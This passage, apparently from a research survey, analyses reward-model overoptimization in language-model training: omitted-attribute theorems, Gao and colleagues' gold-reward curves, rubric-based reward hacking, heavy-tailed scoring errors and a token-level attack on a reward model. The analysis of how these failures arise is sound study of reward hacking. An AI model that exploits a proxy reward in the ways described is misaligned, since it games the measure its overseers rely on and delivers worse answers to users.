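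The compactness condition does hold, because the constraint confines all four attributes to a ball of radius 10. Utility therefore can't fall arbitrarily low, and its minimum in the ball is −20. If the lower bounds were −10, a robot maximizing revenue and engagement quality would still stop with diversity and well-being at 0, since going lower would use resources. The omitted attributes would not be at their lower bounds, so Theorem 1 would fail as well.

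Theorem 1 holds if all the lower bounds are set at 0, because the cost is then strictly increasing over the remaining states. But these bounds rule out the large losses in Theorem 2. Utility now ends at 14.14, which is below the table's starting value of 16 but well above some other possible starting values. For example, a system that began with all four attributes at 2, which leaves some resources unused, would go from a utility of 8 to 14.14.

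The example can be fixed by letting each unit of an attribute below zero free one unit of resource, while the cost of a positive attribute remains its square. The cost is then strictly increasing everywhere, and the compactness condition still holds. The curve is the same up to P = 14.14 and then continues downward. If the lower bounds on diversity and well-being are −50, revenue and engagement quality end at 10 each, and utility ends at −80.

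The rise and fall in the table still hold, because they follow directly from the formula. But the flaw shows that a curve can look just like the one associated with Theorem 2 without meeting the theorem's conditions. The resemblance that Gao and colleagues noticed therefore does not establish that the theorem applies to reward models.

### What the model leaves open

Several quantities that the gold-reward experiments varied have no counterpart in the omitted-attribute model. It has no KL distance, and its measure of time has no units. A larger reward model, or one trained on more comparisons, might cover more attributes, which would mean a higher J. But the omitted-attribute model does not connect J to the number of parameters or comparisons. The proxy is given at the start, and the model does not include its training.

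Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), includes a simulation of a different problem that bears more directly on the effect of data. A robot infers a person's preferences from the orders it receives and can override an order it judges to be a mistake. When the robot's model of those preferences included irrelevant features, it lost some reward early on, but the loss was gone after 100 orders. When the model lacked features that mattered, the robot kept overriding good orders and never recovered, even with more data. The simulation does not vary the amount of optimization, so it has no overoptimization curve to compare with the measured ones.

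The table separates what the model fixes from what it merely allows and what it does not mention.

| | Feature | What follows from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Omitted attributes at the end | At their lower bounds, if the path converges |
| Fixed | True utility at the end | Below any chosen level, if compactness holds and an omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough |
| Allowed | Initial rise | Guaranteed only for an efficient optimizer with the right proxy |
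| Allowed | Single peak | Possible, as are an immediate fall, several peaks, or a fall and partial recovery |
| Allowed | Position of the peak and speed of the fall | Depend on the utility function, the constraint, the starting state and the route |
| Not mentioned | KL distance | No prediction |
| Not mentioned | Size of the reward model | No prediction |
| Not mentioned | Number of training comparisons | No prediction |

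## The view that the curves show omitted attributes at work

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't include KL distance, so they can't directly predict the measured curves. The case for linking the two depends on a shared mechanism. Gao and colleagues made the first part of that case themselves when they asked which kinds of Goodhart failure the coefficients α and β reflect.

### How Gao and colleagues interpret α and β

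Gao et al. expect extremal Goodhart to cause most of the fall in gold reward, and so to account for most of β. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that length is good, but the data don't show where this stops being true. A policy that optimizes the proxy then keeps writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. This was a problem in some of their other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

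Gao and colleagues add that such a failure can also be seen as the proxy "failing to depend on relevant features," citing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. A reader who dislikes long answers cares about something that a reward for length does not track, such as ease of reading. Gao and colleagues also point out a second resemblance, which is that Theorem 2 allows unlimited loss and gold reward falls without limit under both fitted formulas. This resemblance is weaker evidence because the best-of-n data stopped at about 10 nats and everything beyond that is extrapolation.

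They connect α with regressional Goodhart. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains why: when a policy changes only a little, reward changes in proportion to the change and KL in proportion to its square. On this reading, if proxy reward rises by 1.5 per unit of d while α is 1, the difference of 0.5 comes from optimization that selected noise.

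Length could affect this part of the curve too. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will add words without adding information. Gao and colleagues class this as causal Goodhart and expect it to look like noise in their curves. Useless length would therefore slow the rise in gold reward, which would fall only if the added length were harmful.

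The reading of α fits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, where α is not a slope and subtracting it from the slope of the proxy curve has no clear meaning. The team presented all of this as tentative, and in the forum post leogao called the links to the Goodhart categories "initial correspondences." When a commenter doubted that the effects could be separated cleanly, leogao agreed that this is possible for only some kinds of noise.

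### Why ordinary noise can't explain the fall

The strongest part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose that gold reward X is normally distributed across responses and that the proxy equals X + Z, where Z is independent noise. If Z is also normal, the average gold reward of responses with proxy score p is

E[X | X + Z = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This is a straight line with a positive slope. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. With a noisier proxy, the gain is smaller but still positive. Gao and colleagues prove that almost the same formula holds for a non-normal Z that always lies within a small distance δ of its mean.

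The slope has a simple exact form for normal X and any independent noise:

slope at p = 1 − Var(X | p) / Var(X),

where Var(X | p) is the variance of gold reward among responses that share the proxy score p. Gold reward can therefore fall as the proxy rises only at scores where responses with the same score differ in quality more than responses in general do. Noise that stays within one standard deviation of X from its mean can never cause this.

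The measured gold reward falls as proxy reward rises, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart failure is occurring.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* both show that the argument does not rule out heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are not very rare. Nor does it rule out errors that depend on the response, such as those caused by an omitted attribute. The argument therefore rules out the simplest rival to the omitted-attribute view but does not establish that view.

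### An omitted attribute on the KL axis

A more direct argument would derive the fitted formula from an omitted attribute, which neither paper does. The derivation below is this report's own illustration, with assumptions chosen to keep the algebra short.

Let x be the proxy reward, and suppose that it follows a standard normal distribution across the initial policy's responses. It might measure how much detail an answer contains. People value detail at a rate of a per unit, but they also care about ease of reading, which the proxy leaves out. Ease of reading is highest at x = 0 and falls as −cx² on either side. Shifting gold reward so that the initial policy averages 0 gives

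gold reward = ax − c(x² − 1).

The proxy can be optimized by tilting, which multiplies the probability of each response by e^(μx) and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the tilted policy as the one that maximizes a reward within a fixed KL distance, so no other policy gets more proxy reward for the same KL.

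Tilting moves the average of x from 0 to μ and leaves its variance at 1. The log of the ratio between new and old probabilities is μx − μ²/2. Its average under the new policy is μ² − μ²/2, so the KL distance is μ²/2 and μ = √2·d. The average of x² is now μ² + 1, which makes the average gold reward aμ − cμ². In terms of d, this is

R = √2·a·d − 2c·d² = d(√2·a − 2c·d).

This is the best-of-n formula, with α = √2·a and β = 2c. The value of detail sets the early gain, and the damage to the omitted attribute sets the later loss. The table shows the curve for a = 1 and c = 0.2.

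| Average proxy reward μ | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.12 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 3.54 | 0 |
| 6 | 18.0 | 4.24 | −1.20 |

Gold reward peaks at 3.1 nats with a gain of 1.25 and is back where it started at 12.5 nats.

Best-of-n differs slightly from tilting. Mroueh bounds the difference, but only for bounded rewards, and x here has no upper limit. The difference hardly affects the curve's shape, according to a direct calculation from the known means and variances of the largest of n normal draws. With the same a and c, the best-of-n curve stays within 2 percent of d(1.45 − 0.37d) for n from 2 to 1,000. It peaks at about 3.8 nats, or n of roughly 120, with a gain of 1.41.

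The example also fits the story about answer length. Gold reward changes with x at the rate 1 − 0.4x, which stays positive until x = 2.5. Only about 0.6 percent of the initial policy's responses have a larger x. A researcher who examined ordinary responses would find that more detail almost always meant a better answer, and a straight line fitted to them would have a slope of exactly a, because x and x² are uncorrelated in a standard normal distribution. In this example, the omitted-attribute failure is also a case of extremal Goodhart, in the form that Manheim and Garrabrant call "model insufficiency." A simple rule works where the data are because the higher-order terms are small there, but selection then moves to where they are large.

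The quadratic cost may look like a convenient choice, but the recommender example from the omitted-attribute model has nearly the same one. True utility there is P + √(200 − P²), where P is the proxy. For small P, this is approximately

14.14 + P − 0.035P²,

which is again a linear gain minus a quadratic loss. The approximation gets worse as P grows. The exact curve peaks at P = 10, while the approximation peaks at about 14. A parabola is thus a reasonable guess for the early part of such a curve, and a poor guide to how steeply it falls later.

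The derivation cannot predict where the peak should be in a real experiment, because the omitted-attribute model doesn't determine c. The peak would be at the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI reported for reinforcement learning only if c were about 0.11 instead of 0.2. The derivation also doesn't explain the reinforcement-learning formula. A policy that stayed on the tilted path would trace a parabola whatever algorithm produced it, but the measured loss grows as d log d.

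### When omission causes no downturn

The downturn in this example comes from the x² term, and omission alone does not produce one. Suppose instead that all the attributes are jointly normal and that both true utility and the proxy are weighted sums of attributes. Tilting toward the proxy then shifts the average of every attribute, including the omitted ones, in proportion to μ. Average utility therefore also shifts in proportion to μ, so gold reward is linear in d.

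For example, let utility be x + z, where the proxy is x and the omitted attribute z averages −0.5x. Each unit of proxy reward lowers z by half a unit on average, so gold reward rises as 0.71d indefinitely. If z averages −1.5x instead, gold reward falls as 0.71d from the first step. Gold reward is linear in d for any choice of weights or correlations, so it never rises and then falls.

In this linear case, an omitted attribute acts just like noise, lowering α and leaving β at zero. Manheim and Garrabrant reach a similar conclusion about a goal that depends on a factor the metric ignores. If the factor behaves like the expected error, it only worsens regressional Goodhart. An extremal failure requires a nonlinear factor or one with a different distribution.

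The omitted-attribute view therefore requires the harm from omission to grow as optimization proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive this growth from declining sensitivity, which can result from either diminishing returns or rising opportunity costs. Wang and Huang derive it by assuming diminishing returns to effort on every dimension of quality. Something similar is plausible for written answers. To make room for material that scores well, a policy might first cut filler, then useful caveats, and eventually parts of the answer that the reader needed.

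The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes a more general version of the view, called the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis." It holds that optimization drives a policy into the null space of the evaluator, meaning the set of changes that leave the score the same. This explanation is incomplete because optimizing the score doesn't favor changes that leave it the same. In the original model, optimization reduces the omitted attributes because resources are scarce, and taking them from those attributes frees them for the ones that raise the score.

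### Evidence from written rubrics

A proxy's omissions are easier to see when the proxy is a written rubric, because anyone can read its criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. During training, another language model, the verifier, decided which criteria each answer met.

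Three frontier models then compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. In the medical run with the stronger of two verifiers, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. Mistakes by the training verifier can't explain the reversal, since the same three models judged both times, and the rubric itself favored answers that they otherwise considered worse.

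The judges also scored the answers on five dimensions, using a seven-point scale.

| Dimension | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

This is close to what the omitted-attribute view predicts. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 percent to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent in the first group and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent in the second. Answers also made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Because answers became longer, the policy was not dividing up a fixed number of words, so the scarce resource, if there was one,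 was the reader's attention.

The match isn't perfect. The rubrics gave correctness some weight, so they partly resemble a trade-off proxy. Verifier mistakes also mattered, since the loss of overall quality in the medical runs was more than twice as large with the weaker verifier. The comparison covers only the original model and the end of training, so it shows that quality finished lower but not whether it first rose.

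Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about the mechanism correlational. They suggest changing the criteria's weights or adding specific penalties as a next step. If omission is the cause, quality should decline less once the rubric covers what it omitted.

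## The view that the model predicts too little to be tested this way

Deriving the best-of-n formula from an omitted attribute requires several assumptions, including normally distributed proxy scores and a quadratic cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems include neither assumption. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Neth examines how much those theorems establish on their own.

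In the paper, posted in June 2026, Neth treats the curves of Gao and colleagues as a more realistic case of the rise and fall in the model, then asks how general the pattern is. The objection is to the theorem that is supposed to answer this question.

### Two objections to the compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in their introduction that optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy, from any starting state, "eventually leads the principal to be arbitrarily worse off." In Theorem 2, they derive large losses from the compactness condition and a low enough lower bound on an omitted attribute. Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

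The happiness-and-beauty example shows the weakness. It satisfies compactness. If beauty (y) can't go below 0, maximizing happiness (x) under the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 leaves true utility, x + y, at about 4.25. If both attributes start at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

The lower bound keeps utility from ending below its starting value, because the optimizer cannot reduce beauty past 0. With a slightly lower bound of −0.3, utility would end at 3.96, just under its starting value.

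This counts against the broader claim in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's introduction, but it isn't a counterexample to Theorem 2, because they name the low lower bound as one of the theorem's two key criteria. It also makes Theorem 2 hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows the lower bound on, say, the clarity of an answer, or how much gold reward an answer would lose by reaching it.

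The other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Suppose utility can never fall below −10. Then every state that the available resources allow has a utility of at least −10, even one in which beauty is minus a million (the condition ignores the lower bounds on attributes). This set of states is unbounded, so it isn't compact. But a proxy can still do harm when utility has a lower bound. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, but the new function ranks all the states as the old one did. The best state still has both attributes at about 3.32, and optimizing the proxy still drives beauty to 0.

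This objection matters for experiments that measure quality by win rate, as Rafailov and colleagues did. A win rate can't fall below zero, so Theorem 2 guarantees nothing about it. Their win rates still generally rose and then fell.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth accepts Theorem 1, under which an optimizer that converges ends with every omitted attribute at its lower bound. The theorem gives no reason to think that this state is bad, but Neth offers two conditions that would.

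Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. Full optimization of the proxy then can't end in such a state, because it leaves all the omitted attributes at their lower bounds. Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a reasonable settlement would not leave every unrepresented party with nothing.

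Compactness does not imply Minimal Balance. Suppose the constraint in the example becomes 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility becomes x + 2y, and the proxy becomes beauty, y. Compactness holds, but happiness now uses up so much of the limit that the best state has none of it, so optimizing the proxy loses no true utility.

Even where Minimal Balance holds, optimization may improve on the status quo, as it does in the original example when both attributes start at 2. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Full optimization must then end with lower utility than it started with. In the example, the best state without beauty has a utility of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

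The argument from Actual Balance assumes most of its conclusion. Theorem 1 shows that the omitted attribute ends at its lower bound, and Actual Balance is the assumption that all such states are worse than the start. Neth finds this plausible because, if a department's papers lost all significance, no number of them would make up for it. That seems right for departments, but to check the assumption for a reward model, someone would have to identify the omitted attribute and then find out how bad answers are without any of it, which is close to measuring the end of the curve directly.

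### Why a rise and fall settles nothing

Neither condition requires true utility to rise at first. Neth points out that Actual Balance is compatible with true utility falling from the first step, and considers this an improvement on the usual picture because proxies sometimes do harm immediately.

Neth compares only the starting and end states, but a route between them is easy to fill in. On one possible route, the optimizer raises happiness without changing beauty until resources run out, then gives up only as much beauty as it must. This route is efficient by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's definition.

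| Start (x, y) | Utility at start | Highest utility on the route | Utility at end | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6, at x = 4 | 4.25 | Fails |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, at x = 3.58 | 4.25 | Holds |
| (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 6.64, at the start | 4.25 | Holds |

Starting from (2, 2), utility rises by 2 and then loses most of that gain, even though Actual Balance fails. Starting from (3.32, 3.32), Actual Balance holds, but utility only falls. Actual Balance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a rise and fall. Minimal Balance holds in all three rows, so it can't distinguish them.

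The comparison is difficult partly because experimenters measure a fall from the peak, while Actual Balance concerns a fall below the start. The rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues comes closer to the relevant comparison, because judges preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's. But there is no reason to think that training had pushed any omitted attribute to its lower bound.

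The route matters as much as the starting point. From (2, 2), an optimizer could also move in a straight line to the same end state, lowering beauty as it raises happiness. Utility would then rise steadily from 4 to 4.25. Or it could first give up all the beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, lowering utility to about 2, and then raise happiness the rest of the way. The proxy rises throughout on all of these routes, and the theorems hold for each.

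Neither condition could favor one formula over another. Actual Balance depends only on how utility ranks states, so it still holds after any rescaling that preserves the ranking, such as the switch from x + y to the function with a floor. Such a rescaling can turn a parabola into a different kind of curve, so Actual Balance supports d(α − βd) no more than any other curve that rises and falls in the same places. Neth counts the dependence on ranking alone as an advantage, because people can accept the condition without believing that value comes in definite amounts.

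### How long the long run is

Neth acknowledges that these results describe where optimization ends, and that they imply nothing about how fast it gets there without substantive assumptions about the path it takes. Neth cites Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but adds that it would be foolish to count on our proxies outlasting us.

As n grows without limit, best-of-n settles on the highest-scoring response that the initial policy can produce. If that response has a probability of e^−100 under the initial policy, which is plausible for a paragraph of text, the policy must move 100 nats to produce it every time. The best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues reached only about 10 nats, which is too short a distance for a plateau to refute the theorems or for a decline to confirm them.

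Later theorems cover more cases but have the same limitation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) allows utility functions with a floor and also covers trade-off proxies, which get only the exchange rates wrong. It introduces a measure of optimizing power, k. As k increases, the expected proxy value must never fall, and in the limit all the probability must gather where the proxy is highest. This definition fits an optimizer that shifts probability gradually as well as one that jumps straight to the top as soon as k exceeds 0.

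In one of their examples, an agent sets two railway switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The agent has the first three values right but values the collision at 1, so enough optimization always leads to a collision.

How expected human value changes before the limit depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose the agent optimizes by tilting, which reweights each setting's probability by a factor of e^(k × its value to the agent). If all four settings start equally likely, expected human value immediately starts falling from 0.5 toward 0. If the collision starts with a probability of only 1 percent and the other settings share the rest equally, expected human value first rises from 0.66 to about 0.82 and then falls toward 0. The gold-reward experiments probably resemble the second case, since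 bad answers with very high proxy scores are rare among the initial policy's responses. This rarity is a property of the initial policy and cannot be derived from theorems about the limit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to proving that a peak exists. Under their assumptions, fully optimizing a proxy that carries too little information about the true reward ends in catastrophe. They also prove that, for an agent that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty, however little information is allowed, some proxy and some strength of optimization will beat the best policy chosen with no information. But this second result doesn't cover every proxy or locate the peak.

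### What happens when someone specifies the route

The natural reply to Neth is to supply the missing assumptions. In the two-attribute example, a starting state, a cost function and an efficient route are enough. Each level of happiness then determines the level of beauty, so true utility becomes a function of the proxy. Starting from (3, 3), true utility must peak when happiness reaches 3.58, a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

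With more attributes, efficiency no longer determines the curve. In the recommender example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, utility peaks at 20, when the proxy is at 10, if the system cuts content diversity and community well-being equally. Suppose the system uses up all the diversity before cutting well-being, with lower bounds of 0. The system is still efficient, but utility now peaks at 19.4, when the proxy is at 8.2. Utility then drops to 17.1, recovers slightly to 17.3 and falls to 14.14. The cost function, the proxy, the starting state and the end state are the same in both cases.

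Best-of-n avoids this difficulty, because the method itself determines the route. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show what follows. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of responses at proxy rank u, from 0 to 1. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is the average of g(u) under the density n·u^(n−1), and a peak can occur only where

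∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

Anyone with enough scored responses can therefore estimate g and calculate the curve.

Khalaf and colleagues conclude that the curve turns at most once, and that the slopes of g at the two ends determine which of four possible shapes it takes. This conclusion requires that g itself change direction at most once, an assumption missing from their theorem. For example, g(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰ slopes upward at both ends, so their rule predicts that gold reward rises throughout. Instead, it rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at around n = 25, and then climbs toward 1.

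A specified route thus makes a curve testable, but the test applies to all the prediction's assumptions together. If a best-of-n curve departs from the parabola derived from an omitted attribute, the proxy may still omit that attribute, and the error may lie in the assumed quadratic cost or normal distribution. A match is ambiguous too, because the curve depends only on g. Gold reward might fall at the highest proxy ranks because the proxy ignores readability and answers there are hard to read, or because the proxy badly overrates a few strange answers. If g is the same in both cases, the curves are identical at every n.

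Looking at which attributes get worse may be more informative. Wang and Huang define the distortion index of a dimension of quality as the weight the agent effectively gives it divided by its true weight. If the evaluation has weight λ in the agent's objective, the index is 1 − λ for every dimension the evaluation omits. For a dimension it covers, the index is 1 − λ + λr/w, where r is the evaluation's weight on that dimension and w is the true weight. The omitted dimensions always have the lowest index, so they should degrade most. Wang and Huang propose calculating r from the reward model's gradients and estimating w from expert judgments or user studies, so that the prediction is recorded before deployment.

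An index of 1 doesn't in general separate too little effort from too much, although they treat it that way. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5, the dimension that the evaluation covers has an index of exactly 1, yet it gets more than its ideal share of effort because effort moves to it from the omitted dimension. The order of the indices is a safer guide, at least when effort pays off in the same way on every dimension. Even then, the model describes only the final allocation of effort, so it can predict which qualities will suffer but not when gold reward will start to fall.

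## The view that the fall comes from errors in a learned reward

Ordinary scoring mistakes can make a best-of-n curve fall, just as an ignored attribute can. Any reward model will overrate some responses for reasons unrelated to a missing attribute, and a larger n makes it more likely that one of them is selected.

### A rare scoring error

An invented example shows that rare errors are enough to cause the fall. Suppose gold reward follows a standard normal distribution across the initial policy's responses. The proxy includes every attribute that gold reward does, with the correct weights, so the two are equal except that one response in 1,000 gets 10 extra proxy points regardless of its quality.

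With probability 0.999ⁿ, none of the n responses has the bonus, and best-of-n picks the one with the highest gold reward. Otherwise, it almost always picks a response with the bonus. If only one response has the bonus, its expected gold reward is 0, the same as for a random response.

| n | KL (nats) | Chance of at least one bonus | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
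| 100 | 3.62 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 7.01 | 95% | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | over 99.9% | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | over 99.9% | 12.3 | 2.3 |

Gold reward peaks at about 2.3 near n = 140, falls to just under 0.9 around n = 2,600, and then recovers. Every bonus is the same size, so the proxy still correctly ranks the responses that have one, and at n = 10,000 there are about ten of them to choose from. If the bonuses varied around 10 with a standard deviation of 3, selection would favor the largest bonuses, and gold reward at n = 10,000 would be about 0.5 instead of 1.5.

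The same error has a different effect on the tilted policy, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The tilting multiplier, e^(μ × proxy reward), splits into two factors, e^(μ × gold reward) and e^(μ × bonus). The bonus is independent of quality, so the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of gold reward. Average gold reward equals μ, so it rises for as long as optimization continues.

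The bonus slows the rise in gold reward as KL distance grows, because the tilted policy uses up some of that distance making bonus responses more common. Gold reward is 0.5 at 0.6 nats, 0.7 at 3.0 nats, 1.0 at 6.9 nats and 2.0 at 8.9 nats. With a perfect proxy, it would be 2.4 at 3.0 nats. So the error that makes the best-of-n curve fall only flattens the curve of an ideal KL-penalized policy.

### Heavy-tailed errors

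No error in that example exceeds 10 points, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers errors with no upper limit. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Huge errors are then rare, but not rare enough for a KL penalty to limit their effect.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion. A policy that produces such responses 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises average proxy reward by about 15 points at a KL distance of only 0.15 nats. Another policy could achieve the same gain at about 0.002 nats by producing errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses. If proxy reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, no policy could gain more than 0.55 points at 0.15 nats.

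*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves the general version. If proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the initial policy. If gold reward is light-tailed, it can hardly change over so small a distance, so these policies are no better than the initial one. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. According to the paper, it is more likely that proxy reward and KL distance would both grow large.

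Another of its theorems comes closer to best-of-n, because it covers only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. The theorem assumes that the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward of these responses returns to the average before selection. This happens because proxy reward is the sum of gold reward and error, so an extremely high proxy reward nearly always comes from a large error, which carries no information about quality.

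The predicted curve therefore rises and then falls back to its starting level, but no lower. No independent error can take gold reward below that level if the method only reweights responses in favor of higher proxy scores. For any given error, a better response has a higher score, so it gets at least as much weight as a worse one. Independent error is therefore not enough to explain why a trained policy sometimes ends up worse than the original model, as in the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. In such cases, either the errors were related to quality or training did something other than reweight responses by score.

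#### Why best-of-n is less exposed

The policy with a KL distance of 0.15 nats made the extreme responses 10 million times more probable. Best-of-n can't do this, because it makes any given response at most n times more probable.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that if the chance of the proxy reward exceeding x shrinks roughly as exp(−x^θ), the gain in proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). A smaller θ means a heavier tail, and anything below 1 counts as heavy. They conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem. The bound does not cover power-law errors such as the 1/x³ example, whose tails are heavier still. It also applies only to proxy reward, so gold reward can still fall back to its starting level, though more slowly.

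For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the ratio between new and old probabilities instead of its logarithm. This penalizes a huge ratio heavily even if it affects few responses. In the 1/x³ example, the policy with a KL of 0.15 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 11.5.

They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model and a stronger reward model as the gold reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power κ and kept its sign. With κ = 8, a score of 1 stays at 1 but a score of 3 becomes 6,561. Under a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off.

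Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so the altered proxy depends on the same attributes as before, and best-of-n would choose the same responses. Yet under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the altered scores led to a collapse. For the omitted-attribute view, this means that the spacing of a reward model's scores can matter as much as which attributes they depend on.

#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

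Zhang and colleagues made their rewards heavy-tailed on purpose and do not claim that ordinary reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. Direct measurements in another paper suggest that they do not. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal for 16,000 responses written by a chat model. For 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous.

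They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1 percent of the time would be about 13 nats from the chat model, but its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. If the reward were heavy-tailed, a policy could gain much more reward while staying much closer to the chat model.

These tests could miss rare scoring errors, though. If one response in 100,000 had a large error, 16,000 samples would most likely contain none, while a best-of-60,000 search would have about a 45 percent chance of finding one. The search also covered only a tiny part of all possible sequences. In a later experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model at the level of raw tokens did produce heavy-tailed scores, and under a KL penalty the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The attack passed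 the response to the reward model without its prompt, which is quite different from normal training.

### Errors that depend on quality

Since open reward models look light-tailed, *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the decline measured by Gao and colleagues to dependence between the error and gold reward. A response that the proxy badly overrates may have features that people actively dislike. (In a footnote, the paper also allows that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

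This brings the two views close together, since overrating long answers, the earlier example of a missing attribute, is also an error related to quality. But an error can be related to quality without involving a recognizable attribute. The proxy only needs to be less accurate about some responses than about others.

Another footnote in the paper gives an example in which gold reward is again standard normal. The proxy equals gold reward for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean. For the rest, it adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The noise is light-tailed, and the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality.

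Among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold of 1, the average gold reward is 0.74 by direct calculation, because many of them are truly good. At a threshold of 3.5, the average falls to about 0.31, because truly excellent responses are so rare that most of those selected are ordinary ones with large positive noise. As the threshold rises further, the average slowly climbs toward 1. The limit is not 0, as the footnote states, because the best ordinary responses need the least extreme noise to pass the threshold, and at high thresholds they dominate the ordinary responses selected. With either limit, the average gold reward stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the same kind of noise affected all responses equally.

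### Too few comparisons

None of this explains where the errors come from. An obvious source is a shortage of data, and Aouad and colleagues build a theory on it. They imagine a large universe of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a KL budget of K nats. The gain in average gold reward, Δ, then satisfies

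Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part is the limit on gold reward even with a perfect proxy. The M part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. So the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response in the data, or an average response if all of those are worse than average.

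Let Z be the gain from this ideal choice. For any t > 0, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × gain) over those relevant responses. The average of e^(t × gain) for a normal gain is e^(t²σ²/2), so

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

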